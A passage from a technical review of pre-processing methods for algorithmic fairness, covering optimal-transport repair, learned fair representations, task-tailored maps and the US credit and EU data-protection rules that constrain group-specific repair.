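A different way to handle combinations is to move whole records at once. This requires a measure of how far apart two groups are, which optimal transport theory supplies. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich developed it for economics in the 1940s. A transport plan specifies where each part of one distribution should go so that the result matches another distribution. The squared transport distance is the average squared distance moved under the cheapest plan:

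$$W_2^2(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\text{plans}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - y\|^2$$

With a single feature, the optimal plan pairs people of equal rank. The squared distance is then the squared difference between the two groups' quantile functions, averaged over all ranks. In the toy data, everyone in A must move by 1 to reach the person in B of the same rank, so the distance is 1. The score gap is calculated the same way, but on scores and with absolute instead of squared differences.

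The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to the groups. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* weights each group by its share of the population, π_A or π_B, and justifies this target with an upper bound on the accuracy that a classifier can lose. For a single feature there is an explicit solution:

$$F_B^{-1}(u) = \pi_A F_A^{-1}(u) + \pi_B F_{B'}^{-1}(u), \qquad T_s(x) = F_B^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big)$$

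Here F_B refers to the barycentre and F_{B'} to group B. The map finds a person's rank in their group and returns the barycentre's value at that rank. It differs from Feldman and colleagues' map only in that it takes a weighted mean of the groups' values at each rank instead of a median. With two groups of equal size, both maps give the same result, so the toy data again move by +0.5 and −0.5. If three groups of equal size have values of 1, 2 and 9 at some rank, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.

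The weights determine how far each group's features move. With population weights, the smaller group moves further, as in Lazri and colleagues' map. In the Law School data, non-white students' features would move 84% of the distance between the groups and white students' features 16%. Other work, such as *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), weights the groups equally, so each group moves half the distance. Population weights reduce the average change per student from 50% of the distance to 27%, but they increase the change for each minority student.

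Records with several features have no natural ranking, but the transport problem is still defined because the distance between two records can be measured. If group A's distribution has a density, meaning its records are spread continuously rather than piled up on particular values, the optimal plan is unique and sends each record x in A to one record T(x) in B. The barycentre then needs no further optimisation. Each x moves to π_A x + π_B T(x), a point on the straight line from x to T(x). Because this matches the groups' joint distributions, it would catch differences in combinations of features that feature-by-feature repair misses.

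However, an optimal map need not preserve the order of people on every feature. It guarantees only that reassigning destinations among any set of people cannot reduce the total squared distance. The map from (a, b) to (a − 0.5b, b − 0.5a) satisfies this condition. It leaves a person at (0, 0) unchanged and moves a person at (0.2, 1) to (−0.3, 0.9). The second person was ahead on both features but is now behind on the first, so a classifier that relies mainly on that feature would reverse their order.

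*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) extends the idea by computing a barycentre of the features and the outcome together. The repaired training data then also have equal base rates across groups, which is a much stronger intervention than matching the features alone. A map that needs the outcome can be applied only to the training data, because new applicants have no recorded outcome.

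### Partial repair

Total repair may cost more accuracy than an institution will accept, so Feldman and colleagues also let the designer choose a repair level λ between 0 and 1. Their geometric repair moves each person part of the way:

$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,T_s(x)$$

This preserves the order within each group and moves each group's distribution a fraction λ of the way to the target. For two groups, *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) shows that the transport distance between them shrinks to 1 − λ times its original value. If a designer repairs the scores directly, a 90% repair level would therefore cut a score gap of 0.20 to 0.02.

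Group membership can be easy to predict from the features even when the transport distance between the two groups' distributions is small. Predictability depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of the feature space. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The lowest possible error rate for predicting the group from the features, averaged over the two groups, is half of 1 minus the total variation distance.

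*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* compares the two measures on a pair of groups that are each spread evenly over an interval of width 1. If their centres are D apart, the total variation distance after geometric repair at level λ is (1 − λ)D, or 1 if that is smaller. For example, if one group covers 4.5 to 5.5 and the other −5.5 to −4.5, their centres are 10 apart. At a repair level of 90%, the first covers 0 to 1 and the second −1 to 0, so the sign of the repaired value still reveals everyone's group. Repair starts to hide group membership only above 90%, and at 95% the two intervals overlap by half.

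The paper instead proposes random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original value. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most 1 − λ, however far apart they started. With λ = 0.9, the distance is at most 0.1, so even the best possible method of guessing a person's group is wrong at least 45% of the time.

That bound also limits the difference in decisions. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule of thumb, the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other group's. With a total variation distance of 0.1, a classifier that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group can select at most 50% of the other group, which just meets the rule. The guaranteed ratio is lower when selection rates are lower. A classifier that selects only 5% of the disadvantaged group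 could select up to 15% of the other group, a ratio of one third.

In this example, both methods reduce the average distance between the groups from 10 to 1. Geometric repair leaves everybody 1 unit from their counterpart in the other group, while random repair leaves 10% of people 10 units away. A score that rises in proportion to x would have the same gap between groups under both methods. Random repair does better when a classifier can turn a small difference in x into a large difference in score, as a decision tree does by splitting at zero.

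The drawback of random repair is that it treats individuals arbitrarily. At a repair level of 90%, only one member of a same-group pair is repaired 18% of the time. In the example, half of those cases reverse the pair's order, because an unrepaired value in the higher group exceeds every repaired one. So 9% of same-group pairs swap places by chance, which is hard to reconcile with within-group fairness.

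The effect of the choice depends on how far apart the groups are relative to their spread. On the toy data, with a separation of 1, both methods reduce the total variation distance to 0.1 at a repair level of 90%. Single features such as age usually overlap considerably between groups, but whole records can separate groups much more sharply. For example, Ceccon and colleagues predict sex on Adult with an AUC of 0.93.

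A repair can also remove only some of the differences between groups. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, equalise features only among people who share a characteristic that the designer considers legitimate. In their version of the Adult dataset, the protected characteristic is race and the legitimate one is college education, so they repair graduates and non-graduates separately. Differences that arise because one race has more graduates remain. For example, suppose 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates in each group score above a cut-off. If 30% of one group and 15% of the other are graduates, 32% of the first group and 26% of the second pass. Langbridge and colleagues regard this remaining gap as a matter for society, not the algorithm, but whether that is right depends on why the groups' education differs.

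### From a sample to new people

All these formulas assume that the designer knows each group's distribution, but in practice the designer has only a sample. A one-to-one map between finite samples may not exist. Suppose that group A consists of two people with values 0 and 1, and group B of three people with values 2, 3 and 4. Each person in A represents half of their group and each person in B a third, so the optimal plan has to split people's weight. It sends two thirds of the weight of the person at 0 to the person at 2 and one third to the person at 3.

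If each person gets the average of their destinations, with the groups weighted equally, group A has the values 1.17 and 2.33 and group B has 1, 1.75 and 2.5. The groups share no values, so a flexible enough classifier could still tell which group each person belongs to. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* therefore replaces each person with several weighted copies, one per destination. Both groups then have the values 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 with the same weights. This works for training data, but an applicant needs a single decision, so one would have to choose a copy at random or average the copies' scores, and averaging can bring back the difference between the groups.

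The transport plan covers only the records used to compute it, so it does not map new people. With one feature, a designer can find a new person's rank in the group's distribution and interpolate between neighbouring values, but there is no such ranking with several features. The designer could add the new records and solve the transport problem again, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data takes eight times as long. Each update would also change earlier decisions.

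De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, extended the sample map to a continuous function defined for every possible record. The function sends each training record to its original destination and each new record to a mixture of the training destinations. As with an optimal map, swapping destinations among records never reduces the total squared distance moved. They proved that the function converges to the true map as the sample grows, provided that the starting group's distribution has a positive density over a convex region. Counts of prior offences and yes-or-no features do not meet this condition.

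*A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* turns this construction into a repair method called Extended Total Repair. The calculation has two steps. Let p_i be the destination of training person i, and let ψ_i be a number that the algorithm computes for that person. A new record x first receives the destination with the largest value of

$$\langle x, p_i \rangle - \psi_i$$

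where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding features. This divides the space of records into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same destination. The second step smooths the jumps at the borders of the cells as much as possible while keeping the training people's destinations fixed.

A small example shows how limited the smoothing can be. Suppose group A has only two people in the training data, at 0.2 and 0.6, who are mapped to 0.7 and 1.1. The formulas put the border between their cells at 0.4 and replace the jump with a ramp between 0.428 and 0.444. A new applicant at 0.42 is mapped to 0.7 and one at 0.45 to 1.1, although the true map would give 0.92 and 0.95. Simple interpolation along the ranks would be exact here, so the method is useful only for several features at once. With many training records, the cells shrink and the steps become small.

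The paper's experiments provide little evidence about that case. In one simulation with five features, the method repaired only the first, and on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants it repaired only the credit amount. The multi-feature test used three features, 200 training records per group and 40 new ones, and was evaluated only by plotting the results. For real data, the paper recommends skipping the smoothing step where records are dense. In the German data, that meant smoothing only credit amounts above $6,000, a threshold chosen by inspecting the data.

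Langbridge and colleagues design the transport plan on a set of interpolated values instead of the sampled points, so it can handle any new value. The plan is also smaller and takes less computation. Their example is an employer with many past applications, only a few of which came with a voluntary survey about religion and gender. The employer would learn the map from the surveyed applicants and apply it to the whole archive. This still requires a known or estimated group label for every archived record. It also assumes that the surveyed applicants come from the same distribution as everyone else, which is doubtful if people with particular backgrounds are less willing to answer.

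### Small groups and many features

The accuracy of a quantile map depends on how well it estimates each group's distribution. If a group has 25 members in the training data, the estimated rank of a person near the middle of the group is off by about ten percentage points. With 2,500 members, the error is about one point. When groups are weighted by population, the smallest group has the least reliable map and its features also change the most.

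Finer groups make this worse. Six yes-or-no characteristics define 64 subgroups, and dividing the 1,000 people in the German credit data among them would leave an average of about 16 in each. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), Langbridge and colleagues call this problem dilution. They propose collecting records for each subgroup until a new record barely changes the estimated distribution, so the number required depends on how complicated the subgroup's distribution is.

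Under one definition, a subgroup suffers from representation bias if its expected number of records in the sample is below its required number. For example, if a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and needs 200 records, a random sample of 5,000 is too small because it would contain only about 100. The designer needs 10,000 records or a targeted search. The designer still has to choose a threshold for "barely changes", and the rule doesn't help when nobody can collect more data.

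Johndrow and Lum's regression models are an alternative for small groups, because a model with few parameters can be estimated from fewer records than a full distribution. Such a model has less sampling error, but its form may be wrong.

Feature-by-feature repair uses all of a group's records for each feature, so adding features does not make any single map less accurate, but it creates more combinations of features that the repair leaves unchanged. Joint transport covers the combinations but needs records close to each applicant on every feature at once. For example, splitting each of the ten Law School features into a high and a low half gives 1,024 cells, or about three non-white students per cell. With so few records, the map can match the training records almost perfectly and still leave new applicants' groups recognisable. A designer can detect this by training a classifier to predict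 the group from repaired records that were not used to build the map.

Some recent methods train a neural network to represent the transport map, so the map can be applied to any new record. In the tests reported in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, these networks tended to preserve accuracy but left part of the disparity, while methods that work directly on the sample tended to remove more of the disparity but lose more accuracy.

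## Maps trained together with a prediction task

Quantile and transport maps never use the outcome, so they change features without regard to how well each one predicts it. If hair length and work experience both differ between men and women in a hiring dataset, a transport map rewrites both. A designer who knows which outcome the data will be used to predict can instead choose the map's parameters to best balance fairness against prediction of that outcome. Methods that do this differ mainly in whether they make the whole rewritten record independent of the group or only the scores of one model.

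### Membership in prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace a person's features with shares of membership in K prototypes. A prototype is an artificial record in the same feature space as the people, and training decides where it lies. Everyone belongs partly to every prototype, and more to the nearer ones. If v_k is prototype k, the share of a person with features x is

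$$M_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d(x,v_j)}}, \qquad d(x,v_k) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i - v_{ki})^2$$

The α_i are learned weights that set how much each feature counts in the distance. Each prototype also has a learned number w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the average of these numbers weighted by the person's shares. The formula works for any x, so it covers new applicants. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

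$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

The parity term L_z compares the groups' average shares in each prototype and adds up the absolute differences. Giving everyone identical shares would bring it to zero but destroy all information about individuals. The reconstruction term L_x penalises this loss. It rebuilds each record as the average of the prototypes weighted by the person's shares, then adds up the squared errors. Because the original features reveal the group, accurate reconstruction also puts group information back into the shares. The prediction term L_y is the usual penalty for scores that are far from the actual outcomes. It favours features that help predict this outcome, including proxies for the group when base rates differ.

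Zemel and colleagues fixed the reconstruction weight A_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights. As written, the parity term L_z cannot exceed 2, while the other terms are sums over everyone in the training data. The same weights therefore enforce parity less strongly on larger datasets, unless the designer uses averages instead of sums.

Zemel and colleagues learn one set of feature weights for the protected group and another for everyone else, because different qualities can predict success in different communities. In their example, economics grades predict success at university in one community and sports do in another. On the Adult dataset, the weight for "never married" differed most between the groups and was larger for women. The map is therefore group-specific, so the user has to know each applicant's group.

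In the toy data, where x runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 1 to 2 in group B, reaching parity without erasing x requires a separate weight for each group. With one shared weight, the average reconstructed value always rises with x, unless the weight is zero or all prototypes coincide, and either exception erases x. Otherwise, group B's average shares must differ from group A's. With two prototypes at 1 and 3, and weights of 0.25 for A and 0.89 for B, the average share in the first prototype is 0.81 in both groups, so L_z is zero, and each group's members keep their order.

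The score gap is not zero, however. If the prototypes' numbers are 0 and 1, group A's scores run from 0.12 to 0.27 and group B's from 0.03 to 0.50, though both average 0.19. At a cut-off of 0.3, about 24% of B and nobody in A pass. The parity term equalises averages, which does not guarantee demographic parity at every cut-off. Drawing a single prototype at random for each person, with the shares as probabilities, would give the groups identical distributions, but two people with identical records could then get different results by chance.

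This weakness also affects one of Zemel and colleagues' checks. They used a linear model to predict the group from the shares, and its accuracy was close to the 50% of random guessing. When L_z is zero, a linear model's average prediction is the same in both groups. If the groups are the same size, the study's accuracy measure (one minus the average absolute error) is then exactly 50%, even if a nonlinear model could easily tell the groups apart.

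### Moving everyone onto one existing group

In *Fair mapping*, Gambs and Ngueveu (2022) keep the original features and use the group with the highest rate of positive decisions as the target. They call it the privileged group and the others protected groups. They object to intermediate targets such as the barycentre because these can contain records that no real person has, such as a high-school pupil with a doctorate.

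Fair Mapping is trained without an outcome term. Prediction happens only afterwards, when an institution applies its existing classifier to the mapped records. The classifier needs no retraining because it was trained on many similar records.

A neural network called the generator rewrites each record without receiving the group as an input. Its training minimises

$$L_G = \lambda_{rec} L_{rec} - \lambda_{C} L_{C} + \lambda_{gan} L_{gan} + \lambda_{D} L_{S}$$

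Here L_rec is the average change the generator makes to privileged records, which should stay the same. L_C uses a classifier already trained to predict the group from the original records. It is the average probability of being privileged that this classifier gives to mapped protected records. L_gan estimates the transport distance between privileged and mapped records using a critic, a network trained to make its output differ as much as possible between the two. L_S measures how well another network, the discriminator, predicts the group after mapping. Training alternates between improving the critic and discriminator and improving the generator against them.

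Gambs and Ngueveu explain the discriminator with an example in which chief executives are the privileged group and nurses and students are protected groups. If the executives' records form two clusters, a generator could send all nurses to one cluster and all students to the other. Every mapped record would look like an executive's, and the mapped records together could even match the executives' distribution. But anyone could still tell nurses from students, and the discriminator penalises the generator for that.

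No term in the loss limits how far a protected person's record moves. Gambs and Ngueveu write that the critic keeps changes to the minimum, but the critic measures the distance between the mapped group and the target group, not between a person's old and new records. On the toy data, with B as the target, each term has the same value whether group A is mapped by x + 1 or by 2 − x, even though 2 − x reverses the order of everyone in A.

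A generator that does not know the group will tend towards the reversal, 2 − x. It has to leave a person in B at 1.01 unchanged, while x + 1 would send a person in A at 0.99 to 1.99. A typical neural network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope, whereas the reversal requires no jump.

Overlapping groups create another conflict, because people in both groups can have identical records, and the generator cannot both leave such a record unchanged and move it. On Adult, a classifier's error in recognising sex, averaged over the two sexes, rose from 0.14 to 0.26 when both groups' records went through the generator (guessing would give 0.5). When the men kept their original records, the error fell to 0.05, so sex was easier to recognise than before any mapping. With four groups defined by sex and race, results varied widely between splits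 of the data.

The choice of target group also matters where base rates differ, as in the Law School data (92% for white and 72% for non-white students). If an existing classifier's average scores match these rates, perfectly mapping non-white students' features onto those of white students would raise its average prediction for non-white students to 92%, 20 points above their actual rate.

Gambs and Ngueveu warn against training a new classifier on the mapped records and then using it on unmapped ones, since it would have learned only one group's distribution. *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* reports a related failure, in which a classifier trained on synthetic data with little disparity could still produce a large disparity on real data.

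### A map for one fixed classifier

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, design the map for a single fixed classifier. Their map is a table of probabilities for replacing each possible record with each other possible record. They choose the table that minimises the difference between the groups' decisions among people with the same outcome, subject to a cap on the expected prediction error. The problem is convex, so standard methods are guaranteed to find the best table, whereas adversarial training of neural networks has no such guarantee. The calculation assumes that the designer knows the joint distribution of features, group and outcome, which is unrealistic for records with many features. Letting the table depend on the group can lower the minimum achievable disparity and never raises it.

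They show that a map can imitate any adjustment of the classifier's decisions if and only if there is one record that the classifier always accepts and another that it always rejects. The map does this by sending each person to one of those two records. The rewritten features then encode only the decision, so they are tailored to this classifier and useless for anything else.

### Independent features and independent predictions

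Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, give a general argument for tailoring. It rests on the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the group s:

$$\rho(X, s) = \sup_{f,g}\, \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,g(s)], \qquad \mathbb{E}f = \mathbb{E}g = 0,\quad \mathbb{E}f^2 = \mathbb{E}g^2 = 1$$

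ρ is 0 only if the features and the group are independent, and 1 if the features determine the group. Ordinary correlation can miss a dependence that ρ detects. In the earlier example, where one group is all at 0.5 and the other is half at 0 and half at 1, ordinary correlation is 0, but the distance from 0.5 identifies the group perfectly, so ρ is 1.

Let h be any model that scores the features. Every function of the score h(X) is also a function of X, so the search for the best f covers fewer candidates when only the score is available. Therefore

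$$\rho(h(X), s) \le \rho(X, s)$$

Suppose that hair length reveals sex perfectly, work experience has the same distribution in both sexes, and a hiring score uses only experience. Then ρ is 1 for the records and 0 for the scores. A method that requires only the scores to be independent of sex needs no changes here, but one that requires the features to be independent of sex must alter everyone's recorded hair length.

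Sohn and colleagues conclude that making all the features independent of the group may sacrifice too much predictive accuracy, but the inequality alone does not prove this. A map could make all the features independent of the group by replacing each one with the same fair score. A model for this outcome would then lose no more accuracy than the fair score itself does. The stricter requirement is a disadvantage when there is a limit on how far records may move, because the map uses some of the allowed movement on differences that do not affect the scores.

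### Training the map and the classifier together

Sohn and colleagues set such limits. Write X̃ and Ỹ for the rewritten features and outcomes. Their problem is

$$\min_{G}\,\max_{V}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde Y, h(\tilde X))\big] + \lambda\, R_V\big(h(\tilde X), s\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \Delta_X \le \delta_X,\;\; \Delta_Y \le \delta_Y$$

where G is the map, ℓ is the prediction loss, and h is the model with the lowest loss on the mapped data. Δ_X and Δ_Y measure how far the features and outcomes have moved, and δ_X and δ_Y are the budgets for those changes. Nobody can compute the HGR correlation directly in general, so a network V estimates the dependence between scores and group. The quantity R_V is larger the more dependence V detects. With the best V it is at least ρ², and it equals ρ² when there are two groups and the model makes yes-or-no decisions.

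In each training round, the computer maps the records with G and trains h to predict the outcome from the mapped records. It then trains V to detect the group from h's scores, and adjusts G to lower both the prediction loss and the scores' dependence on the group. If G has moved the records further than the budget allows, the computer raises the penalty on movement.

The model h trains without any fairness term to imitate later users, who will fit ordinary models, so any fairness has to come from the data. The feature map takes the group but not the outcome as input, so it works for new applicants whose group is known. A second map may change some training outcomes. This can make the scores fairer without raising the loss on the altered outcomes, but it worsens predictions of the true outcomes. Sohn and colleagues recommend changing outcomes mainly when they are hard to predict. A version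 of ρ that compares people with the same outcome extends the method to equalized odds.

Their first theorem bounds the cost in accuracy when the outcomes stay unchanged. Leaving the data alone is one of the permitted maps, so the best map must do at least as well on the combined objective. If L and ρ are the loss and dependence of an ordinary model on the original data, and L̃ and ρ̃ those of h on the mapped data, then

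$$\tilde L + \lambda \tilde\rho \le L + \lambda\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde L - L \le \lambda\,(\rho - \tilde\rho)$$

With λ = 10, a value from their tests, the theorem allows the loss to rise by as much as 3 when ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a logarithmic loss of at most 0.69, so this bound guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the loss could rise by at most 0.03, but training would push much less strongly towards fairness.

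### When later models stay fair and accurate

A data holder who releases mapped records doesn't know which models others will train on them. Sohn and colleagues derive conditions under which those models inherit the properties of h, the model trained with the map. Training must choose h from a set that contains the later users' models. For example, the set of large neural networks contains linear models. The loss and the models must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. New applicants' records must go through the same map. Users may build new features from the mapped ones but may not merge in other data.

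Under these conditions the loss L_k of a later model on the mapped data satisfies

$$L_k \le \tilde L + 2M\delta_Y + M(M_k + \tilde M)\,\delta_X + \Delta_k$$

M is the Lipschitz limit of the loss, and M_k and M̃ are the Lipschitz limits of the models. Δ_k is how much more loss the user's kind of model has on the original data than the kind used for h. The bound holds because the user could always keep the model that was best on the original data, and small changes to the records change its loss only a little. With M = 1, both model limits at 2, a feature budget of 0.05, unchanged outcomes and Δ_k = 0.01, the later model's loss exceeds that of h by at most 0.21.

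The fairness guarantee is weaker. Write C for the whole allowance added to L̃ above. For yes-or-no decisions, the reduction in ρ for the later model is at least the reduction achieved for h, minus three quantities. These are the amount by which h's kind of model was more unfair on the original data, C/λ, and

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\rho(h, h_k)}$$

which measures the disagreement between the decisions of h and of the later model h_k. Suppose that two equally large groups have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. Then ρ is 0.2, and removing the disparity completely reduces it by 0.2. Even if the first two deductions are zero, the theorem promises an improvement for the later model only if ρ(h, h_k) exceeds 0.98. When half of all people are accepted, that means the two models disagree about fewer than 1% of them.

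Two good models for a hard prediction task often disagree about far more people than the theorem's condition allows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so later models may be fair without meeting it, and in the benchmark tests their fairness usually did improve. Those tests are the main evidence, though, because the theorem rarely applies at realistic levels of disparity. It also doesn't cover tree-based models, a popular choice for tabular records, because they are not Lipschitz. In the tests, results generally varied less across later models when Sohn and colleagues left out gradient boosting, which combines many trees.

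Training h alongside the map appears to matter. On face photographs, a map trained against a frozen classifier made that classifier fairer but did little for a smaller network trained later on the mapped images. The jointly trained map improved both. Methods that build fairness directly into a classifier's training reached slightly better trade-offs than the map, as expected, but they require everyone who trains a model to cooperate.

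### Using the map for another outcome

These guarantees apply only to models that predict the outcome used in training. Suppose each person has two features, a test result and a grade, each distributed like x in the toy data, and the training outcome depends only on the test result. Barycentre repair moves every person by 0.5 on each feature, a total squared distance of 0.5. A map tailored to that outcome needs to move only the test result, which halves the squared distance and leaves the grades unchanged. But if someone later uses these records to predict an outcome that depends on the grade, with a score of half the grade, the score gap is 0.5, the same as with no map.

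Zemel and colleagues put the parity requirement on the representation, which protects against part of this problem. If the average shares are equal across groups, any score that is a weighted sum of the shares has the same average in both groups, whatever outcome it predicts. Accuracy isn't guaranteed in the same way, because the shares keep only what the reconstruction and prediction terms preserved. Zemel and colleagues tested this on Adult by removing age from the features, training the representation for income, and then predicting age from the shares with a linear model. Compared with predicting age directly from the features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the difference between men's and women's average predictions fell by more than 97%. This was a single test with one extra outcome, and it used a linear model, for which equal average shares guarantee equal average predictions.

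A map that makes only the scores independent offers neither protection. A law school that had trained such a map for bar passage would need to train another, using data on first-year grades, before giving the records to someone who wants to predict those grades.

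## When group membership is unknown or may not be used

Using a group-specific map requires knowing each applicant's group. Many institutions never record it, and some that do are not allowed to use it in decisions. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) cites research in which most practitioners regard limited access to such data as a major barrier to using fairness methods.

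### The compliance-team arrangement

Lazri and colleagues propose that a lender's compliance team handle the group data and that its model builders never see it. When an application arrives, the compliance team looks up the applicant's group, applies that group's map and passes only the mapped features to the model, which scores them without a group label.

The arrangement works only if nobody outside the compliance team sees the original and rewritten records side by side. In the toy data, the barycentre map adds 0.5 in group A and subtracts 0.5 in group B, so anyone who sees 0.2 become 0.7 knows that the applicant belongs to A. A loan officer who has the application form on file could make this comparison. A lender that bases its reasons for refusal on the rewritten record could also cite an income that the applicant never reported.

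### Whether the score still depends on the group

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1.5 in an equally large group B. The barycentre map adds 0.25 in A and subtracts 0.25 in B, so two applicants with the same raw value of 0.8 get 1.05 in A and 0.55 in B. A score that rises with the mapped value ranks the applicant from A higher, although the two records differ only in group. The final score is h(T_s(x)), where h is the classifier and T_s is the map for group s, so it depends on both x and s no matter which team computes T_s.

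Defenders of the map can reply that the score is statistically independent of the group, so a person's score gives no information about their group. They can also argue that the two applicants were not really alike, since a value of 0.8 is higher than 80% of group A but only 30% of group B. If x overstates everyone in B, using the group is the only way to interpret x correctly.

Both descriptions are accurate, because independence is a property of whole groups, while the objection concerns two people with the same record. The map does well under a law against unequal results, which is applied to the score distributions, but the arrangement is weak under a law against considering the group, since that depends on how the lender treats each person. Lazri and colleagues note that US credit law bars lenders from considering a protected characteristic "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless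 an exception applies, but they treat the pre-processing step as permissible without arguing the point. The compliance team is part of the lender, so moving the use of the group from one team to another doesn't obviously change what the lender has considered. In 1991 Congress went further in employment and banned adjusting test scores by group.

### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) sets out its detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's overview page for the regulation lists credit applications, standards of creditworthiness and denials among the aspects of a transaction it covers. Rewriting applicants' records before scoring them probably falls within that coverage.

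The passage of Regulation B that Zhou and Mareček quote also bars lenders from requesting or collecting an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions generally concern information needed to test compliance with fair lending rules. They allow a compliance team to hold group data for testing a model, but do not clearly allow a lender to use it in every applicant's score.

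Until 2026, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed one group, even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to narrow a score gap, but the ban on considering the group was an obstacle to doing so with a group-specific map.

The CFPB proposed to remove the effects test in November 2025 and issued the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026. The amended regulation states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to the law firm briefing *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026), this was the first time the CFPB had taken that position in the nearly 50 years since the law's enactment. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed,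 and adopted the rule as proposed. Its effective date was July 21, 2026.

The same rule narrowed the exception that would have best suited a group-specific map. Regulation B allows special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for people who share a characteristic and have had less access to credit. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the rule bars programmes that for-profit lenders offer or join from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates for-profit programmes for historically underserved people.

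Under the CFPB's reading, ECOA no longer gives a lender any reason to close a gap that neutral features produce, but a lender that closes it with a group-specific map still risks violating the ban on considering group membership. The agency changed its regulation, not the statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree. If they don't, lenders will again have legal reasons both to close the gap and to avoid using group membership, and methods that do both will be the most useful.

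Another CFPB rule, issued on May 1, 2026, revises the data that lenders must collect on small-business credit under Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It drops pricing, reasons for denial and the finer categories of race and ethnicity, with a compliance date of January 1, 2028 (CFPB, 2026). Without the finer categories, researchers can't use these records to estimate separate distributions for smaller ethnic groups.

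### European rules on sensitive data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An organisation therefore needs an exemption from this limit to use a separate map for each ethnic group, but not to use separate maps for men and women. The maps for men and women are still subject to ordinary data protection and discrimination law.

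Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the organisations that use high-risk systems) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of the regulation describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to the exemption in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

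The change entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The duties on high-risk systems apply later, in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 4a does not require those who gained the permission in 2026 to correct bias. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on July 1, 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

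Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it supports using ethnic data to build a map. Using such data on every new applicant is harder to fit within the article's conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces. One condition requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A quantile map can meet this condition, because the designer can estimate each group's distribution, keep the resulting curves and delete the labelled records. Lazri and colleagues' map cannot, because its trees consist of labelled training records. Both kinds of map still require each new applicant's group while in use. That could count as continuing correction, or as a routine use that the exception was never meant to allow. In a joint opinion of January 2026, reported by the National Law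 Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that processing under the exception remain strictly necessary and clearly circumscribed.

The organisation must also prevent other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This seems to allow a compliance team inside the lender, but not an outside company that collects applicants' ethnicity and maps their records for several lenders. A data holder could still release one adjusted dataset, as Johndrow and Lum suggest, because a totally repaired record carries no information about the group. But the recipients could not lawfully send the holder the ethnicity of their new applicants for mapping.

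Finally, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot achieve the correction effectively. The methods below are therefore legally relevant, because if a map built from published population statistics closes enough of the gap, it is hard to argue that a map using individual ethnic labels is strictly necessary. Even where Article 4a permits the processing, it does not settle whether giving different scores to two applicants with identical records is discrimination.

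### One map for everyone

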